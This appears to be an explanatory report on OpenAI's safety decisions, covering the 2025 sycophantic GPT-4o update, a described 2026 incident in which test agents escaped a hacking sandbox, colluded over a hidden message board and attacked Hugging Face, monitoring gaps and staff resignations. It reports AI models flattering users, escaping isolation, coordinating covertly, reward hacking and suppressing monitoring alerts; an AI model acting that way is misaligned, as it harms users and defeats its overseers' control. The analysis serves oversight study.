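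Training on user feedback also made the A/B test much less useful as a safeguard. The test counted thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly measured the same kind of feedback OpenAI had trained the model to win. A model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well, so the positive result confirmed that the training had worked but was weak evidence that the model was good for people.

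### The decision

According to OpenAI's postmortem, the company had to decide whether the "subjective flags of the expert testers" alone were enough reason to hold back an update that had done well in evaluations and A/B tests. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Neither account names the person who made it. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed who authorized the release as one of several unanswered questions.

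OpenAI had a reasonable case for launching. HH had done well on the tests that could block it, and users preferred it. People whose job is to judge tone will find something to dislike in most models, and a company that stopped for every such objection would rarely release anything. OpenAI could also reverse an update in about a day, so a mistake would do less harm than in a product that can't be recalled.

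But the vibe check existed to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so when it caught one, the other results would usually look fine. Overruling the testers because those results were good defeated most of the check's purpose. OpenAI could also have delayed HH until it had a rough version of the sycophancy evaluations that, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were already in development. It considered the update too subtle to announce in advance, which suggests that a delay would have done it little harm.

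The testers had to argue for a delay without a score to support it, while the product team had figures on user preference and daily return visits. Many practitioners in the interview studies described the same disadvantage. At OpenAI, it affected even specialists whose job was to judge the model's behavior.

### Whether the testers flagged sycophancy

In the postmortem, OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy because some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Citing three employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior created an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Their story mentions the channel before the launch decision but doesn't say when it was created.

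Both statements can be true. A tester might have written "the tone feels off" in the formal review and discussed sycophancy with colleagues on Slack, or the testers who worried about tone may not have been in the channel. Excessive validation is also a matter of tone, so two people could describe the same behavior in different words. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", which could include the discussions in the channel.

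The postmortem still gives the impression that testers had a vague unease they understood only later, whereas in the Times account the team had identified the fault and was discussing it by name. If the channel opened before April 24, OpenAI's statement is accurate only in the narrow sense that nobody entered the word in a test report, and it omits what readers would most want to know, that the team was already discussing the fault. OpenAI had a reason to describe the warning as vague, and the employees had a reason to call it clear. Three employees agree that the channel existed, which makes that claim fairly credible, but its timing and contents remain uncertain.

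Company records could settle this. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### Back to another sycophantic version

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Complaints started right away. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

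The previous version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, and it was more balanced than HH. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not return to a version before GG because the company wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding.

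OpenAI had therefore ranked sycophancy below capability again, this time knowing about the problem. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on GPT-5's safety tests, says that the company did adjust the system prompt of the model that stayed in use, but that a prompt has less influence than changes to training. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

Ridicule led OpenAI to fix HH within days, but the less conspicuous fault in GG lasted for months. In March, Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of psychological distress, so OpenAI could not tell how common such conversations were.

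The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions. The count also can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

### The 0.07% estimate

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users. It also estimated that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group.

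The estimate covers people who showed possible signs of illness while using ChatGPT, including many who would have been ill without it. OpenAI also points out that rare conditions are hard to detect, comparing its method to a medical test. If 1 person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is right 99% of the time, the test will flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. A stricter test would flag fewer healthy people but miss more sick ones. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Those studies estimate how many people may be vulnerable, which doesn't contradict a count of people showing signs in one week.

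As with the hypothetical heart attack advice, the ranking depends on whether the problem is measured by share of users or by number of cases. Only 0.07% of users is a small share, but it amounts to half a million possible emergencies a week. In its August system card for GPT-5, OpenAI had described emotional dependency and distress as important but apparently rare, and therefore hard to measure.

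By October, OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 mental health conversations selected because they were likely to produce bad answers. The August version gave acceptable answers 27% of the time, and an updated version 92%. Because the cases were chosen for their difficulty, the 27% does not describe ordinary use. But the test revealed a large fault in a model that millions of people were already using, and engineers had reduced it within about two months.

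### Code Orange

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusions. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again.

The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

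HH had won its A/B test partly because more people came back to it each day, so OpenAI was again setting a target that a sycophantic model could help it meet. Growth does not always conflict with safety, since people also return to a product because it is useful, and OpenAI says that it wants "healthy engagement". But in the fall of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely people may use it more, but it is a reason not to treat daily use as a sign that people are doing well.

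### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In its postmortem, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with model behavior, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised better offline evaluations and more openness about updates and their known limitations.

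The company soon began measuring sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training GPT-5. On an offline evaluation where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These tests are a less independent check if they were graded with the scoring method used in training, but the improvement was large. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available until February 13, 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

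OpenAI's later system cards contain less about sycophancy. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives no score for it. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have sections on hallucination and mental health but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately, and it has made tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies a standard part of its safety review. These tests cover some of the most dangerous effects of flattery.

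OpenAI has also improved its offline testing. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the final answer in each, and used software to label problems in the results. This should help with faults that appear in ordinary conversations, if someone has created a label for them.

There is less evidence that a poor result on these tests stops a launch. In November 2025, about a month after the Code Orange, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. The model did slightly worse than the October model on offline tests of mental health and emotional reliance, though better than the August one. OpenAI said it would investigate further. There is no evidence that the growth goal influenced the release.

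A release in August 2026 is a harder test of the promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that one of ChatGPT's new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI had seen no increase in bad answers during trials with live users, so it released the model and said it would look into the disagreement between the tests. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly given reassuring results from users more weight than a warning from another source. The live trials had since improved, because OpenAI was now looking for harmful answers and not just for approval. But such answers are rare, and OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 card that small live trials give very uncertain estimates of how often they occur. Such trials are therefore a weak reason to set aside a clear offline result.

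The GPT-6 models that reached ChatGPT in October 2026 brought a larger decline. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) that the score in tests of emotional reliance among users under 18 fell from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.734 for GPT-6 Luna, the new model for free users. If the score is the share of acceptable answers, as in OpenAI's similar tests, the failure rate on these difficult cases rose from about 7% to about 27%. OpenAI updated the model again on October 29.

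None of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise. A model can do worse than its predecessor and still pass a blocking test, and a company can formally accept a risk. System cards describe models that shipped, so they would not normally mention a candidate that OpenAI rejected. OpenAI says its flagship GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model acts as intended, before even its own staff could use it. That is a real launch gate for behavior, although OpenAI presents it as protection against harmful cyber actions, not flattery.

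OpenAI has kept much of its promise to measure behavior and publish the results. In 2025 it released HH with little explanation, but its cards for routine updates now include unflattering scores. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also set rules for disclosing cases in which its models hide mistakes or invent data. The promise to block launches is much harder to confirm. The cards for GPT-5.1 and the August 2026 models don't state what score on a behavior test would have stopped the release, so outsiders can't tell whether a bad result can block a launch or OpenAI only tracks it.

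## The security alert at OpenAI in June 2026

The flattering version of ChatGPT reached users because OpenAI gave its testers' doubts too little weight. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's staff had to decide what to do about an automatic alert from a test of new models. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) left the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the break-in began.

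On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a long technical report on the incident and a blog post summarizing it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The report gives most of the dates. CrowdStrike, a security firm assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, helped validate the key findings. Nobody outside the company has published the messages in which staff discussed what to do, so the account of their decisions comes largely from OpenAI.

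### What staff saw, and when

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and had cut many of them off from the internet. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others through an unauthorized channel. The team also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team it was or whom the team told.

On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a probe of a network to find which services respond. On-call responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found the agents using a shared internal service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The responders advised that the run did not need to stop.

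The shared service crashed late on July 4 under the agents' traffic. During the recovery on July 5, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service, and they opened a security incident. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were on the public internet again shortly after midnight on July 8.

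Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find out what its own agents had been doing until after another internal alert on July 19, and it connected them to the break-in on July 20.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Days from the start of the break-in (July 11) | Days before discovery (July 19) |
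|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Unauthorized messages and internet access | Not published | 46 before | 54 |
| June 27 | Network probing, traced to a hacking test | Advised that the run could continue | 14 before | 22 |
| July 5 | An outage and signs of administrator control | Repaired and rebuilt the service | 6 before | 14 |
| July 7 | A rebuilt service | Resumed the tests | 4 before | 12 |
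| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement | Asked about OpenAI's own data | 6 after | 2 |
| July 19 | Unusual account activity | Stopped the runs | 8 after | 0 |

The tool caught related activity little more than a day after agents first gained administrator access to the shared service on the evening of June 26. OpenAI then lost three weeks because of how people interpreted the alert.

Even on July 19, responders didn't begin shutting down the active runs until 17:37 UTC, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert came at 12:03. During that time, agents read 956 entries in a store of OpenAI's passwords and keys.

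### Why the run looked safe to continue

OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call responders advised against stopping. The most likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert set off by hacking is much weaker evidence of a problem there than it would be elsewhere.

An alert is weaker evidence of an escape in a hacking test than in ordinary office work, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that agents escape in 1 of every 100 runs, and that the alert goes off in 90% of those escapes. If it also goes off in 1% of harmless runs, as it might in office work, an alert means about a 48% chance of a real escape. In a hacking test, perhaps 60% of harmless runs would trigger it, and the chance falls to 1.5%. A responder who stopped every such run would nearly always interrupt a test that was working properly.

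Stopping the tests also has a drawback, because OpenAI uses them to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It turns off some protections during testing so that the results reflect the model's full ability. However, the harm from a short pause was probably modest. When the July outage interrupted the tests, OpenAI had them running again within three days.

This reasoning excuses a responder who dismisses the alert, but the responders on June 27 investigated and found agents communicating when they were supposed to be isolated. In ExploitGym, a model's task is to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program, so neither the message board nor the route through the network was part of the task.

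A security responder might still have missed why this mattered. Responders usually check whether an outsider has broken in and whether any data has left, and on June 27 the activity appeared to come from OpenAI's own test. Alignment researchers are the ones who ask whether agents should be cooperating. OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior doesn't always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident. The staff in the accessibility study had the same trouble with problems that belonged on two lists.

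Different staff also knew different things. One research team had seen the messages in May, and the on-call responders found the message board in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in July were unaware of the board and of what the agents' communication meant. The research team's observation in May could easily have failed to reach them. The June finding is harder to explain because responders had identified the board only eight days earlier, and OpenAI doesn't say why the leaders hadn't heard about it.

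The signs were much stronger together. Anyone who saw only one of them could reasonably treat it as a local fault. An agent that got online once, for example, might have found a badly configured connection. But agents that got online in May, probed the network in June and controlled a server by July were showing a pattern, and the obvious response was to ask what they would do next.

OpenAI's two published accounts give different impressions of the June decision. The technical report includes the advice to let the run continue, but its closing table of key events does not, and the blog post omits the June 27 alert. Someone who read only the blog post would learn that a team saw something in May and that a server failed in July, but not that responders had investigated in between and let the test go on. The blog post is more self-critical about the early signals in general, though, saying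 that some "should have" led to an earlier response, where the technical report says "could have".

### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI had software that might have detected the pattern. Its chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning a model writes while it works and look for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. They covered many of the company's largest training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the tests involved in the incident.

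That gap was understandable before July. Coding agents work on real company code, while tests are supposed to run in a sealed environment, so a limited monitoring budget would go to the coding agents first. This made sense only if the test environments stayed sealed, and by the end of May at least one team had evidence that they didn't.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This test favors the monitors, because OpenAI improved their ability to catch this kind of behavior after studying the incident. A page also has no effect unless someone acts on it. OpenAI had two weeks' warning from the June 27 alert, without any new monitor, and the people who received the alert let the run continue.

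### A repaired server and the same agents

The July repair would have been a sensible response to an ordinary intruder. Responders closed the route the agents had used, removed shared credentials and reported the flaw to the supplier. Logs show three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses, so the repair had some effect.

But OpenAI then let the same kind of agents back in. The people who repaired the server had treated the incident as a flaw in its software, so they fixed that flaw and didn't address the agents' behavior. The agents found another flaw. Rebuilding the service had also erased the message board, which was the visible sign of the problem, but the agents still tended to create one and had a new board by the evening of July 8.

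So stopping the run on June 27 probably would not have been enough. The break-in came from tests OpenAI launched from July 7 onward, through a flaw its staff did not yet know about. If OpenAI had stopped the June run, patched the server and started again, much the same thing could have happened a week earlier. A stop would have helped if it had given someone time to connect the June finding with the May one and to hold off on the tests until they understood both.

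Acting in May might have achieved more, because OpenAI was still training the model that later led the attack. The company reviewed the training afterwards and found that serious cases of unauthorized communication had become more common as training went on. Agents that cheated by probing their surroundings had sometimes earned higher scores, which taught the model to do so again. In late May, engineers could perhaps have blocked the channel and corrected the scoring before the habit grew, instead of having to contain a model that had already learned it by July.

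Flaws in the test also contributed. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. When OpenAI checked during its investigation, it found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents that could not finish a task honestly kept looking for another way. A few broken questions in a test would normally look like a minor quality problem, since they make every model's score slightly too low, but here they gave very persistent agents a reason to try to get out.

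### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI's main change to triage is that anyone who wants to continue a run after an alert in the most severe category now needs a reason, much as with a launch-blocking test. In June, someone who wanted to stop the run apparently had to justify stopping it. When one of the new monitors raises such an alert, it pages responders at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

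The rule would probably have helped on July 19 if the monitor had put the activity in the most severe category. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something. Even with another 30 minutes to investigate, a pause would have come by about 13:03 UTC, 100 minutes before the agents read the stored passwords and keys and about four and a half hours before the shutdown began.

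June 27 is a harder case because "false positive" can be read in two ways. The responders established that the activity was real, so the rule, read literally, would have required them to pause the run. But the term can also mean that the activity is real and nothing to worry about. A responder who believes that hacking is normal in a hacking test could clear the alert in five minutes and believe they had followed the rule.

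Much therefore depends on how OpenAI defines a severe alert. In August, the company was developing a framework that would assign each kind of behavior a severity level and a required response. The behaviors it listed include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, both of which responders could have recognized on June 27. The framework would help most by settling in advance which behavior is normal for a hacking test, so that one person on duty doesn't have to decide.

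OpenAI also promised clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. There was some need for these rules. The technical report says on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, but not whom they advised or who made the decision. The rule on restarts may prove more important, given what happened after July 7, but neither account says who will be able to approve a restart or what they must check first.

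Other measures make it easier to stop a run. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It is building a way to halt every run of a given type at once, and working towards ending tests automatically if nobody answers a page. It also held back some training while it improved its safeguards.

The rule could fail if there are too many alerts. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 runs a day and wrongly puts 1 in 10,000 in the most severe category. Responders would get ten false alarms every day, each with a 30-minute deadline, and colleagues would complain about every needless pause. The responders would soon be under pressure to find reasons to clear alerts quickly. OpenAI hasn't published how often its monitors page people or how often those people pause a run, figures that would show whether the rule works.

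A deadline for responders also depends on the alert reaching them. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general pointed out in his lawsuit that OpenAI had reported a new problem in early October, in which agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

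### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

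Human responders had little time to triage. Within a few hours of the first message on July 8, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. Of the 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. OpenAI's responders could not have kept up by reading alerts one at a time, so their useful decisions were those they made before July 8.

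The investigation provides almost no information about those decisions. OpenAI limited the period it covered to June 26 through July 13, which left out the May sighting and the discovery on July 19. Nearly all the records the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed to exclude the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but about the agents' behavior and the data. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not have confirmed its account of June 27.

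Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say nothing important to their conclusions is missing apart from the removals they note. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because there was so much material to read, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and it made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. They also write that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgment calls about drafting and editing.

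OpenAI's technical report mostly describes agents looking for the answers to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because many already believed that their tasks were impossible. This correction suggests that outsiders with similar access to the human side of the incident might correct something there too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's list of requirements for a thorough inquiry includes complete records and the ability to interview staff.

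### What OpenAI had not disclosed

On the day the reports came out, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left some matters undisclosed. In September, the *New York Times* and the BBC reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to get into other organizations' systems, including an Australian government website. A coalition of 15 states also demanded more openness from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

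The number of reported incidents grew further in November. According to the state's complaint, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If that is right, outsiders don't know how staff ranked at least 53 of them. Some may have been trivial. OpenAI's technical report described the Hugging Face incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but 80 losses of control would make at least the first step, agents getting past the limits of a test, look fairly common.

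### California's allegations

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that its culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Some OpenAI staff have also made that last charge. The suit is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

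He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had got out in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring a sign, unlike missing it, requires understanding it first. OpenAI's account supports "missed" for its leaders in July, because it says they did not know about the message board. Neither word fits the June 27 responders well, because they noticed the sign, looked into it and misjudged it. "Ignored" would be right if one of them had warned of an escape and been overruled, but no public internal message shows that.

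The state and OpenAI also disagree about how the company learned of the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its own tool raised the alert on July 19, that responders began stopping the runs that day, and that it contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about stolen credentials. The report's account is more detailed, with times given to the minute. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16 and its replies on July 20 helped confirm the link. In both accounts, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening.

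Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has obstructed his inquiry. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, the state sued without records of the internal discussion of June 27.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This claim has some support, since in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit groups make similar allegations against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI. The incidents they list include a false report to the Philadelphia police, which officials attributed to an Anthropic model. Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards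 it had strengthened. OpenAI did publish the June 27 advice, even though it is embarrassing and outsiders would probably not have known about it otherwise.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, impose civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and take any profits from the alleged violations. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order would probably matter more than the penalties. OpenAI wrote the 30-minute rule itself and can relax it if pauses become too expensive, but it would need the court's permission to relax a similar rule imposed by court order.

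## Resignations and staff accounts of shrinking test time

OpenAI's rule on severe alerts gives responders 30 minutes to investigate before they pause a run, but the time staff get to test a model before launch depends mostly on the release date. Since 2024, current and former employees have complained that this time is shrinking. They have also complained that safety work gets too few people and too little computing power, and that safety teams have too little say over launches. Some of these claims name a model, a number or a date, so the company's records could confirm or refute them. Others are judgments about culture or priorities that may be well informed but that outsiders cannot check.

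### Leike's resignation and the GPT-4o tests

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, the same week the company launched GPT-4o. He and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people. Leike complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities. Sutskever also left that week, but wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

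Whether safety took a back seat is a matter of judgment, but Leike also complained more specifically that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power to the team in 2023, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Kahn reported later in May 2024 that, according to people familiar with the team, it never received that share. The pledge was meant to run for four years and the team lasted about ten months, so a shortfall at that point would not strictly have broken the pledge. It would still support Leike's account of which work came first, and OpenAI's allocation records could show whether there was one.

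Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 were left by August. He described those who left as "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company was proud of its safety record, but didn't address the number. Kokotajlo had been gone for four months when he gave the count, which covers specialists in long-term risk, not the people who tested current products. He also acknowledged that some who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

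In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed a new set of catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. An anonymous employee, whom The Verge also quoted, said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and added, "We basically failed at the process." An OpenAI spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

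The charge that nobody expected the tests to affect the launch date is more serious than the early planning of the party, which proves little because companies have to book rooms in advance. A test may officially be able to block a launch, but if the schedule leaves no time to act on a failure, staff can do little more than record the result.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI was about to release o3, a model trained to reason through problems at length, and had given some testers less than a week.

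| Model | Released | Reported time for testing | Who had that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | Testers in general |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About a week | Staff running the catastrophic-risk tests |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week | Some testers |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because they describe different groups of testers and OpenAI could reuse tests it had written for earlier models. They also come from employees and testers, most of them anonymous. But in July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, confirmed the general direction in a memo to staff obtained by WIRED, which said that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly".

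OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This is reasonable, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model at once, and a week of automated testing in 2025 may have covered more than a month of manual testing in 2022. But automation helps less with faults that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

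Automation also speeds up testing more than repair. If a model launches in ten weeks, testing takes four and retraining takes three, a team that finds a serious fault can retrain the model and still have three weeks to check the result. If the launch is two weeks away and automation has cut testing to one week, the team can test just as thoroughly but won't have time to retrain. It can add a filter or an instruction to the prompt, accept the risk, or ask for a delay. So OpenAI may be right that its tests are as good as before, even though its staff are right that they have less time to make the model safe.

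This would also affect how engineers rank problems. When the schedule leaves no time for retraining, a fault that needs it either becomes a reason to delay the launch or moves to the backlog for the next model. People who know that a delay is unlikely may stop asking for one.

### The merger of safety and research

Chen's memo announced that OpenAI's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had now put its safety organization under a research leader twice in less than two years.

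Chen argued that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Gizmodo also quoted him as writing that faster releases had brought "bigger coordination challenges around safety". A safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch can only patch the faults it finds. If its members are there when engineers choose the training rewards, they can object while a change is still easy to make. Someone involved at that stage might have questioned the weight on thumbs-up ratings before the April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. The security alert of June 2026, when different teams held different pieces of the evidence, also suggests that OpenAI had a coordination problem.

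Critics quoted by The Next Web worry that a safety team inside the research organization has less independence, and so less power to delay or block a product. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the merger, aidatumpoint points out that Glaese reports to Chen. If Jain's team and the people building a model disagree about a launch, the first two executives who can settle the dispute are also responsible for producing new models. The commentary also objects that OpenAI responded to the strain of faster releases by moving teams around when it could have slowed the releases.

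Both arguments can be right, because Chen's is mostly about training and the critics' is mostly about launches. The merger could prevent many ordinary faults and still make it harder to stop a release over a serious one. Much depends on whether safety staff can take an objection past Chen. They may be able to take it to the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, which has the authority to delay a release. But the committee can act only on problems it learns about, and a report that passes through two research executives may be softened before it arrives.

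By early October, OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). This is some evidence that a bad test result could still stop a launch, whatever the merger did to the safety teams' independence.

Heidecke was one of several people who left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year. The aidatumpoint commentary goes too far in treating all such exits as complaints that OpenAI's structure doesn't match its mission. Sutskever left expressing confidence in the company. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI until October 2024,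 left on good terms and said he wanted more freedom to publish.

Turnover can disrupt safety work even when people leave happily. Jain is the third person to run safety systems since 2024, after Lilian Weng and Heidecke. When an executive accepts a risk in one release on the understanding that engineers will fix it in the next, somebody has to remember the agreement. Staff in the accessibility study lost track of the experts they needed after a reorganization, and a company could easily lose track of a promised fix in the same way.

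### Warnings from Anthropic

Until 2026, most public criticism from departing staff concerned OpenAI. That year, two researchers left Anthropic with warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February. In a letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions." He was well placed to see safety work lose out to other work, but he didn't say what had happened or exactly why he was leaving.

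Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and in posts quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

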